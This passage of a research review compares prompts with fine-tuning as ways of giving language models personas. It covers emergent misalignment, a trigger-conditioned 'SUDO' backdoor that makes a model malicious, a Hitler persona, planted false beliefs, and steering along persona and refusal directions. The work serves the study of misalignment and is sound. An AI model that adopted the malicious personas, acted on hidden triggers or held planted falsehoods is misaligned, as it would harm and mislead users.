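To test this, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the biographical facts and then prompted it with contrary examples. In these examples, an assistant answered personal questions by saying it was an AI with no body or birthplace.

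After two passes through the training data, the model identified itself as Hitler 71 per cent of the time, and the contrary examples recovered 68 per cent of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified itself as Hitler 99 per cent of the time, and the examples recovered only 14 per cent of the lost alignment.

A similar pattern would appear if training and prompts added to a single variable, even if training never weakened the prompt's effect on that variable. Suppose the contrary examples always subtract 3 from the log-odds of the character. They would reduce a probability of 71 per cent to 11 per cent, but a probability of 99 per cent only to 83 per cent. To tell whether training had weakened the prompt's effect, researchers would need to compare that effect in log-odds at each stage of training.

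A simple sum does not explain why, in the models from the first two passes, four or eight contrary examples made the Hitler identity more common, even though every answer in them came from an AI assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer layout resembled the training data, and that this resemblance at first had more effect than the content. A prompt can thus be evidence both for and against a trained persona.

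They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 to show the persona only when a tag was present. Contrary examples reduced the identity from 60 per cent to zero when they carried the tag, but raised it to 72 per cent when they did not. The researchers infer that the model had separate beliefs about who speaks with the tag and who speaks without it, so untagged evidence for an assistant strengthened the contrast between the two. The rise is less certain than the fall, because a 12-point difference could be due to chance if it rests on about 100 answers per condition, as in their main experiment.

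If they are right, the shared variable is more complicated than a single number for each persona. The prompt and the weights would both have to set a rule for when each persona applies, and a model could hardly represent that rule by moving an activation further along one direction.

### Examples that spread only after training

Names of German cities, Israeli dishes and birds make up three other datasets from the work on weird generalisation. Putting up to 90 examples from them in a prompt produced essentially no change of persona. The effects of fine-tuning on such data do spread beyond the examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists personas from earlier eras and a pro-Israel slant among the known effects of these datasets.

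Berczi and colleagues think that a prompt needs to point to a coherent persona that is common in pretraining data. This agrees with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that biographical examples evoked famous characters far more reliably than obscure ones. But it doesn't explain why training on the same bird names evokes a nineteenth-century speaker. If training can produce that character, the model must be able to represent it, and a prompt containing those names should make it at least somewhat more probable.

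Perhaps the prompts contained too little evidence. A prompt presents each example once, while training can go over hundreds of them repeatedly. The model may also matter, since Betley and colleagues found the bird-name effect in GPT-4.1 but a much weaker one in open models.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) raise a third possibility in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name. In later conversations with Michael, the model wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in only 8.1 per cent of its answers. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, that figure rose to 71.9 per cent, and the model rarely wrote this way to anyone else. Gemma 3 4B behaved similarly.

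The extra data helped, even though they contained nothing old-fashioned, because they separated the name Michael from the task of naming birds. When every example has both, the model can learn to associate the old names with either one. Clarke and colleagues argue that it tends to associate them with the task, so its behavior in other conversations doesn't change. Once other users receive modern names for the same task, only the name Michael can account for the difference, and the model then carries the old-fashioned manner into any conversation with him.

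They found the same effect with examples of cheating that included an inoculation prompt. Adding normal answers under an ordinary prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

Berczi and colleagues' tagged prompts also contrasted the character's answers with the assistant's, but they do not report trying this with bird names. Bird names might therefore have failed in a prompt because there was no contrast, rather than because of a limit on what prompts can do.

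Three datasets are too few to show which kinds of example spread from training but not from a prompt. Ye and colleagues have published 6,575 small datasets that cause unexpected behaviour when a model is fine-tuned on them, including one group that produces a nineteenth-century persona. Seventy-two per cent of the full collection had the intended side effect in all five other models they tried. Each dataset has only about 150 examples, so researchers could put many of the datasets in prompts and compare the results with those from fine-tuning.

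### Whether a prompted model is playing along

A reader who tried to replicate the work by Berczi and colleagues suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a role, rather than changing its belief about who it was. When given 15 of the biographical facts, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wrote that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile, and then discussed what such a person might believe.

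One of the researchers reported seeing the same behaviour and agreed that personas from prompts are "largely role-play". They still saw a connection with persona selection, because the prompted model takes on the character and often behaves like it. Prompting might differ from fine-tuning only in whether the model is aware of playing a character. In early results, some prompted answers showed this awareness in the first person, some showed it in the third person, and others did not show it.

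A model prompted to play Hitler can infer his opinions on unrelated questions from information about him in its training data. It would then show the same side effects as a model fine-tuned into the role, even if the prompt had not changed how it represents itself. Similar spread would therefore show that both models draw on the same knowledge of the character, but not that they use it in the same way.

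The framing experiment can be interpreted the same way. Gemini became broadly misaligned when the prompt invited it to continue harmful behaviour, and an added system instruction to treat the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate of misalignment to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict their results. A fine-tuned model has no such invitation in its input, so its misbehaviour on unrelated questions is harder to explain as instruction-following.

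### Spread to similar questions

Researchers can compare which questions a habit spreads to, as well as how much it spreads. Li and colleagues used a model's activations from before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the average training question. After fine-tuning on bad examples, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

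Li and colleagues then compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models under two kinds of prompt. One was a system prompt that asked for evil behaviour, and the other contained eight evil answers to general questions. The correlations between distance and harm were:

| Method | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
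| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 |
| System prompt | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 |
| Eight examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 |

The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The comparison does not establish this, because the prompts, unlike the training data, contained no insecure code. The researchers apparently still measured distance from that code in all three cases, and there was little reason to expect a general request for evil to have the most effect on questions that resemble requests for code. A fairer test would put the insecure code itself in the prompt. The results for system prompts also varied greatly, and in Olmo the correlation was almost the same as after fine-tuning.

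Still, training can spread a behaviour to new questions because they resemble the training questions, without the model taking on a malicious character. The best demonstration is *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on answers that were appropriate in their own setting. One set of answers recommended keeping or sharing research data so that others could check the results. The trained models then gave similar recommendations about the private data of mobile app users.

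The researchers call this context confusion. They created three pairs of settings, and the rate of misaligned answers rose in all of them:

| Training examples | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
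| Descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The misbehaviour mostly stayed within the matching area. No trained model gave misaligned answers more than 2 per cent of the time on the questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

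Their explanation is that training adds Δ*Wx* to a layer's output, in the earlier notation, so two questions with similar activations *x* receive similar additions. Bakman and colleagues found that the training and test questions had similar activations before training, and that training shifted those activations in similar directions. When they added the average shift for the training questions to the original model's activations on the test questions, the model gave more misaligned answers. Making the two kinds of question less similar during training reduced the misalignment in most cases, but the model also fitted the training examples slightly less well.

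This is hard to explain as the selection of a character, because a person who preserves research data is not especially likely to disregard privacy. It also gives no reason to expect the same spread from a prompt, which leaves *W* unchanged. The researchers did not test whether putting the training examples in a prompt has the same effect.

They did use prompts to try to repair the trained models. A general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed results and sometimes made the misalignment worse. Giving the models between 2 and 32 examples of good answers from the affected area worked much better, removing nearly all of the misalignment in every case except Llama 3 8B on the equal treatment of men and women. That model also had the highest rate of misaligned answers after training, at 51.1 per cent. One exception proves little, but it is consistent with Berczi and colleagues' finding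 that contrary examples recovered less alignment as the trained effect of the Hitler persona grew stronger.

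## Whether prompts and training move the same internal directions

A model prompted to play a villain and a model that became malicious through training can give the same bad advice through different internal causes, so researchers have also compared their activations. If prompting and training both increase the same internal variable for malice, a vector derived from prompts should also detect malice that comes from training.

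### How prompts yield a vector

Most of this work uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Heyman and Vandeputte describe the method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). Each trait has five instructions that ask for it, five that ask for its opposite, and 20 questions. The model answers every question ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 answers for the trait and 1,000 for its opposite. A judge model then scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two remaining sets at one layer.

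In *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, the negative instruction for empathy tells the model to respond with detachment and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses this kind of contrast for 53 traits.

The vector includes everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If cold answers are shorter, answer length becomes part of the vector for empathy. Researchers therefore add the vector to runs without the instruction and check whether the trait appears.

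### Measuring training along these vectors

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a range of datasets. Some contained openly malicious, flattering or made-up answers, and others contained narrower faults, such as mistakes in medicine or mathematics. The researchers measured how far training shifted each model's activations along each persona vector, at the last token before the answer. The shift along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much the trained model showed that trait (0.76 to 0.97). Shifts along the vectors for other traits also correlated with how much it showed that trait (0.34 to 0.86), so some of the movement probably reflects a general change that raises several bad traits together.

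They could also predict, before training, how much of the trait a dataset would produce. They compared the answers in the dataset with the answers the model would have given to the same questions, and measured the difference along the vector. Datasets with a larger difference produced more of the trait. This helps developers preview a round of training, but it is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the prediction only requires malicious text to score high along the vector. Training on such text could make a model malicious by some other means.

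*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains how training could move a model along a persona vector even though it changes weights rather than activations. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector *b* to the activations on every run. If *b* = α*v*, where *v* is the persona vector, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering along *v* with strength α. The adapter described earlier, which made Gemma 3 12B cautious, came close to adding a constant vector.

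Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on health questions with either malicious or merely incorrect answers. Training on the malicious answers moved the model's activations much further along a vector for evil derived from prompts and made the model much more malicious. Training on the incorrect answers caused almost no broad misalignment, although similar data had a strong effect on GPT-4o.

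They also trained a version of the model to be malicious only after a trigger, such as the word "SUDO" at the start of the question. The training data contained 500 malicious answers to questions with the trigger and 500 ordinary answers to questions without it. The model's malice and its position along the vector both rose sharply when the trigger was present and stayed near their original levels when it was absent. The model's position along the vector therefore depended on both the trigger in the prompt and the training that gave the trigger its effect.

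Two features of the study make overlap more likely, whether or not prompting and training share a mechanism. First, GPT-5 wrote the malicious answers under a prompt that began "You are an evil assistant", and the vector comes from similar instructions, so the experiment resembles context distillation. Second, the researchers averaged activations over the model's own answers, and two models writing malicious text will probably have similar activations because the text is similar. Chen and colleagues avoided this second problem by measuring activations before the answer began. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

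Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on bad car advice, found relevant directions with a sparse autoencoder rather than building them from prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Several of the features that became more active when fine-tuning made the model misaligned seemed to represent bad characters. The most influential, which the researchers named the toxic persona feature, activates in ordinary text mainly on quotations from morally questionable people. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations made those models behave better.

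The researchers changed the feature and the behaviour followed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. This also suggests that fine-tuning can use a direction that the model needs to process text about villains. A prompt written in a villain's voice would probably activate the same feature. But a persona vector for evil and a toxic persona feature come from different methods and models, and their similar roles don't show that they are the same direction.

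### Which directions exist before alignment training

The persona vectors above came from models that had already been through alignment training. If that training created the directions, prompts and further fine-tuning could both move them even though pretraining played no part in forming them.

Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* built its vectors from descriptions of a character instead. One description said that a man called Alex intended to cause harm, and the model had to continue a situation in which Alex found his neighbour's lost wallet. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, vectors built this way could steer the model after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The vector for malice reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining. Vectors from the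 base model also steered the finished assistant. Results on a second model, Apertus 8B, were similar.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters rather than single traits. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, including consultant, pirate and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the averages varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lay almost at the consultant end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other directions.

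The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told in a prompt that it was a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen". When pushed this way, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience.

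A further test shows that persona prompts work partly through this axis. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activations' position along it:

*h* → *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis and τ is the minimum. The formula raises any activation below the minimum to the minimum and leaves the others unchanged. Applying it across several layers reduced harmful answers to prompts with harmful personas by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of ability. But the axis can't be the whole explanation, because prompts to play an angel and a demon moved Qwen about the same distance from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

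Two tests suggest that much of this structure comes from pretraining. When the base version of Gemma read answers written by the tuned version, the main directions separating the roles were nearly identical to the tuned version's. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in a text in much the same way, but it may not use those directions to write as them. To test whether it does, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis they had found in the tuned versions. Given the opening "My job is to", the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often about a religious purpose. The direction seems to have represented helpful humans first and become associated with being an AI later.

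However, both ends of the axis come from the same trained weights, so it measures how prompts move a model away from its trained default, not how training produced that default. To show that alignment training moved a model along the axis, researchers would have to give the base and trained versions the same text and measure the difference along the axis. Lu and colleagues propose tracking the effects of training data this way in future work. They also doubt that a single linear direction fully captures the assistant, and suspect that some of its character is in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

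### Refusal and safety prompts

Earlier work on refusal also found a direction that predates alignment training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in chat models that separates harmful from harmless requests and controls whether the model refuses. In an appendix, they reported that the same direction also separates these requests in the corresponding base models, which don't usually refuse. They concluded that safety training had connected refusal to something the model already represented, rather than building the direction from scratch.

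What the direction represents in a base model is less certain. The direction might track harmfulness, which a model needs to recognise to predict text about crimes and accidents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* cites evidence that models encode harm and refusal along different directions. If so, safety training may have added the connection between harm and refusal, and a shared direction would not imply that the steps after it were shared.

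In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests already occupied different regions without a safety prompt. Adding one did little to separate them further. It moved both kinds of request in a similar direction, towards the region where the model was more likely to refuse. This fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses, not how well it recognises unsafe requests.

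These results make it plausible that safety prompts and safety training both act on a direction for refusal. But one study examined the effect of training and the other the effect of prompts, and their directions were identified using different methods. A direct test would measure both effects along the same direction in a single model.

### A prompt pushes harder at some tokens than others

Steering usually adds the same vector at every token. To see whether prompts act in this way, Heyman and Vandeputte took answers that a model had written under a prompt and ran each one through the model again without it. Since the words were identical, any difference in activations came from the prompt:

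Δᵢ = (activation at token *i* with the prompt) − (activation at token *i* without it)

For a prompt that asked for flattery, Δᵢ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It tended to be large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become either flattering or neutral.

They then tried to imitate prompts with two simpler kinds of intervention. One added the same vector at every token. The other also used a single direction, but calculated the strength at each token from the activation there. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over evil, flattering and fabricating personas. Scores are out of 100, and each was measured at the intervention strength that made the answers as coherent as the prompted ones.

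| Intervention | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Original persona vector, one layer | 30.2 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 50.1 |
| Strength varying by token, one layer | 74.7 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 91.3 |
| Strength varying by token, all layers | 96.4 |
| The prompt itself | 95.7 |

Varying the strength of the intervention helped a great deal in one layer but much less when the intervention covered all layers. This may be because the model's own processing can turn a uniform intervention into one that varies in strength. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding a fixed vector produced activations unlike the prompt's in the layer where researchers added it, but the activations became more similar in later layers.

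The study compared prompts with steering vectors, not with fine-tuned models, so it does not show that training, unlike prompting, pushes activations equally at every token. A weight change contributes Δ*Wx*, which also depends on the activation *x* at each token. Even if training added a constant vector in an early layer, the effects could be uneven in later layers. Zhao and colleagues' patching results also suggest that trained behaviours can depend on particular tokens.

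The study also gives a baseline for comparing prompted and trained models. In Llama 3.2 3B, from the tenth layer on, the best imitation was closer to the original prompt than differently worded prompts for the same trait were to one another.

A single direction per layer was not enough to imitate every kind of instruction. For some formatting requests, training the imitation to match the prompt's activations barely improved the match. Results from personas may therefore not apply to prompts that ask for a particular layout or number of sections.

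### Nearly perpendicular directions can have similar effects

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared directions from prompts and from fine-tuning more directly. For most of their 11 tasks, they found one direction per layer by contrasting prompts with and without an instruction. They also trained two kinds of rank-1 adapter, LoRA (which changes weights) and ReFT (which changes activations), on ten examples of the desired behaviour. Each adapter learns to push in one direction per layer.

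In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to turn negative film reviews into positive ones. It succeeded 11 per cent of the time without an instruction or other help, and 96 per cent of the time with an explicit instruction. Without the instruction, it reached 94 per cent with the prompt-derived direction, 94 per cent with LoRA and 95 per cent with ReFT. Yet the prompt-derived direction was nearly perpendicular to those from LoRA and ReFT, with average absolute cosines of 0.03 and 0.02 respectively. Two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

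Across all tasks and four models, the average cosines between prompt-derived and fine-tuned directions ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. The two adapters' directions were often not much closer to each other, with averages between 0.01 and 0.19. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the methods produce similar behaviour on most tasks, although there were large exceptions. For example, on the overcomplicated vocabulary task, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 89 per cent with the prompt-derived direction but 32 per cent with LoRA.

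The low cosines suggest that fine-tuning and prompting rely on different directions, but they were computed from the direction in which each adapter pushes, not from the total change in the model's activations. Later layers process that push and may turn it into movement along the prompt-derived direction.

Hsu and colleagues pushed the model's activations along a random direction in each layer and trained only the rule that set the strength of the push. Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 19 to 63 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for prompt-derived directions. Random directions were competitive with prompt-derived ones on six of the 11 tasks. A random direction is very unlikely to be the one the model uses to represent C++ or step-by-step reasoning, so the later layers must have turned the push into something useful.

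### How much directions from prompts differ from one another

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much a steering vector depends on the prompts used to build it. He studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers. For each behaviour, he built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five examples or the answer.

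The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error explains little of this range. Braun used 250 pairs of prompts in the main comparison, and for one prompt type, vectors from only 100 pairs mostly had cosines above 0.9 with a vector from 500 pairs. Where he recorded the activations mattered more. He recorded them at the answer for prompts that included one, and just before the answer for the others. A model computes different things when it is choosing an answer than when it has just read one. The three most similar prompt types all included the answer, and the cosines between their vectors were from 0.61 to 0.86.

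Despite these differences, the seven kinds of vector had similar average effects, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one were usually easy to steer with the others. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types, so two vectors with the same average effect can succeed on different questions.

A cosine of 0.07 between a prompt vector and a training vector would thus be no lower than some cosines between two prompt vectors. Cosines also depend on when in pretraining the vectors are extracted. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that the earliest working vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining, but could still steer the finished model. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that training vectors also vary between repeats of the same fine-tuning.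 A fair comparison needs activations from the same tokens, in addition to the baselines described earlier.

### Why a cosine can't identify a cause

The cosine of two vectors *p* and *t* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*p*, *t*) = *p*·*t* / (‖*p*‖‖*t*‖)

It gives weight to every part of the vectors according to its size, whether or not that part affects the behaviour. Suppose a model's activations have only three dimensions, and a prompt and a round of training each make it malicious:

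| Change from the prompt | Change from training | Cosine | What makes the model malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 7, 0) | (1, 0, 7) | 0.02 | A rise in the first number |
| (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 | A rise in either the second or the third number |

In the first row, the prompt and the training produce malice through the same change, even though the cosine is low. Both raise the first number by 1, and returning it to its original value would remove the malice in both cases. The large changes to the other numbers don't affect malice. For example, the prompt might also have made the answers theatrical, while training made them short.

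In the second row, the cosine is high even though the causes differ. The first number might represent an informal style that both changes produce but that doesn't make the model malicious. Returning the second number to its original value would stop the prompt from making the model malicious but would not remove the malice produced by training.

The first row also shows how the persona vector studies can be consistent with the near-zero cosines. Chen and colleagues measured movement along one chosen direction, which corresponds to the first number. That movement can track malice almost perfectly even if most of the change from training is in other directions. Hsu and colleagues compared whole directions, so changes with no effect on the behaviour could hide a small shared part. Grant and colleagues' inoculation prompts still worked after they removed training's push along the persona vector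 for malice, which suggests that the rest of the change can matter too.

A high cosine is even less informative when it compares whole activations. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B under a personality prompt with a version fine-tuned for personality, while both answered a personality questionnaire. The cosine was above 0.90 in every layer, which the paper interprets as strong alignment between prompted and trained traits. But it appears to have compared the full activations rather than the changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to them. When two versions of one model read the same question, their activations share a lot of information unrelated to personality, such as the question's grammar and topic.

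Suppose the original activation is (100, 0, 0), the prompt changes it to (100, 10, 0) and training changes it to (100, 0, 10). The cosine between the two new activations is 0.99, but the cosine between the changes is zero. Researchers can avoid mistaking similar activations for similar changes by subtracting the original model's activations on the same text before they compare.

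## Whether a trained character goes deeper than a prompted one

A model can answer as Darwin without representing his mistaken claims as true. If training made a model represent those claims as true, while a prompt only made it repeat them, training and prompting would have different effects inside the model even when the conversations looked the same.

Researchers test the depth of a change in three main ways. They use a truth probe to see whether the model represents the character's claims as true. They challenge the model to see whether it stands by those claims. They also check whether the change affects the model's values and its reasoning about matters outside the role.

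### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests of this kind for single facts. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For the prompted version, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and used the most effective one. For the trained version, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

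Both methods affected the model's reasoning on related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. With either method, an ordinary truth probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the correct one as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

The prompted models often abandoned the planted claim under pressure, while the trained ones usually kept it. The researchers applied this pressure by telling the model to ignore what it had been taught and reason from first principles, or by having another model argue with it for four turns. They also trained a stricter probe, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, to tell planted falsehoods from truths. It identified all but the most plausible of the claims planted by training.

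The online post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects to tests like these because a false statement in a system prompt doesn't, it argues, give a model a belief in the sense that matters. Any test on which a prompt scores well must then be a poor test of belief. We can't assume that here, because the question is whether a prompt can change a model as deeply as training does. But the results do show that a prompted model and a trained one can reason alike and give similar readings on an ordinary probe, yet differ in persistence.

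A trained character's greater persistence may only mean that training shifts the same variable further than prompting does. A challenge that lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount has less effect on a probability that starts closer to 100 per cent. A prompted model can also work out which claim to discount because the text being challenged is in its input, whereas a trained model has no such text.

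### Darwin's mistakes

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted these tests to ten historical figures and five general character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they generated 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether exists but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Comparing the two sets shows whether a change follows the character's beliefs or makes all falsehoods look truer.

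They compared five ways of changing a model: a system prompt, biographical examples in the prompt, SFT on 300 in-character answers, the character training developed by Maiya and colleagues, and training on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. The last method doesn't produce a historical character, so they tested it with other false statements, including denials of historical atrocities.

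To compare different models, they put each probe's raw scores *r* on a common scale:

*z* = (*r* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Here *F* and *T* are the average scores of known false and known true statements, so a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. The lift is the amount by which training raises *z*. To test persistence, the researchers had the model assert a claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." To test reasoning, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

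| Training | Lift for false claims | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lift for character training is how much more the character's mistaken beliefs rose at layer 30 than the falsehoods the character would have rejected, which is a slightly different measure from the other two. At layer 56, where the original probe worked better on text in chat format, this difference was 0.201 for character training and close to zero for SFT.

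A persona prompt lowered the probe's raw scores for all kinds of statements, including true ones, but it lowered them less for the character's mistaken beliefs than for falsehoods the character would have rejected. At layer 56, this gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.46 with 32 biographical examples, 0.93 after SFT, and 0.56 after character training. By this measure, SFT added little to the system prompt's effect, and character training had less effect than the system prompt alone.

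The measures may disagree partly because character training changes the direction that best separates truths from falsehoods. Probes retrained on the character-trained models had an average cosine of 0.40 with the original probe, compared with 0.82 after SFT. The effect of biographical examples depended only partly on whose life they came from. At layer 30, facts from the right person's life produced a gap of 0.88, while facts from other people's lives produced a gap of 0.67.

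The model playing Darwin often backed down when challenged but stayed in character. After SFT, it withdrew its claim about the aether, saying "I confess I am no physicist". The persona prompt partly explains this, since it described Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But modesty doesn't explain why the SFT models stood by 64.9 per cent of the true statements their characters believed and only 14.2 per cent of the false ones. The SFT models were also more likely to stand by false claims that scored higher on the probe. The model's own knowledge apparently still affected how it played the character. With prompts alone, the models stood by their characters' false beliefs even less often.

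### Two problems with the comparison

The SFT and character-trained models again kept the persona's system prompt, so their results can't show how deep the character would go without it.

The misaligned models differed from the others in the content of their training as well as the method. Their data presented bad medical advice as fact, whereas Darwin's data included his memories of Brazil and his thoughts on whether people can change. To check whether the amount of training explained the difference, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to speak as Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, the same number as for a misaligned model. The Lovelace model stood by her mistaken beliefs 3.3 per cent of the time, while the misaligned model stood by its false claims 45.8 per cent of the time. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the content still could, because training on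 false claims might teach a model to persist in false claims of any kind. The misaligned models did stand by false statements in every category, including basic geography.

The lift of 0.28 is also averaged over only two of the 13 categories of statement, both about historical atrocities. The average across all 13 was about 0.11.

SFT and character training are easier to compare, because both used the same characters and kept the prompt. The models stood by 14.2 per cent of the claims after SFT and 48 percentage points more after character training. Because the SFT rate was so low, prompting and SFT can't have differed by more than about 14 points. How developers train a character may therefore matter more than whether they use light training or a prompt. Of the four persona methods, only character training clearly lowered the probe's scores for modern truths that the character's era rejected.

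### Prompts that change what a model treats as true

Some prompts change a model's representation of truth far more than a Darwin prompt does. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations for true and false answers to yes-or-no questions. Some of the training prompts told the model to give the opposite of the correct answer, so that the probe would not simply track the answer the model was expected to give.

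They then replayed written conversations to the model. In one, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on these questions had fallen from 77.8 per cent to zero. It was still 95 per cent accurate on general questions. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and slight in one with 4 billion.

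Science-fiction stories had much less effect than these conversations. In a scripted argument about whether the model was conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes in belief.

Slocum's prompts appeared to change the model's representation of truth more than Sturgeon's did, perhaps because Slocum's presented the claim as a fact about the world. A Darwin prompt is openly a pretence, like the science-fiction stories, so the model can produce Darwin's opinions without treating them as facts.

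Training on descriptions of a model's behavior can also make the model behave that way when putting the descriptions in its prompt does not. The online post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment with documents about a biochemistry mistake that Qwen3 supposedly makes, along with the correct answer. With up to 30,000 tokens of these documents in its prompt, the model attributed the mistake to Qwen but did not make it. After training on about 20,000 documents, the model made the mistake, more often when a system prompt called it Qwen than when the prompt called it Claude.

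The trained model was much less likely to adopt a mistake that could harm a user, such as one about a toxic gas. This suggests that it didn't simply imitate whatever the documents said about Qwen. The comparison with prompting was unequal, since the training set contained about 20 million tokens, hundreds of times more than the prompt.

### A two-sentence Voldemort

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the reverse, with a short prompt going deeper than fine-tuning. The team made models speak as Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie, and scored them on two scales from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures how firmly the model speaks as the character, including after a request to step out of the role. Value drift measures how far its answers to harmful requests and moral questions become more harmful. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort:

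| Method | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning to show the character only with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

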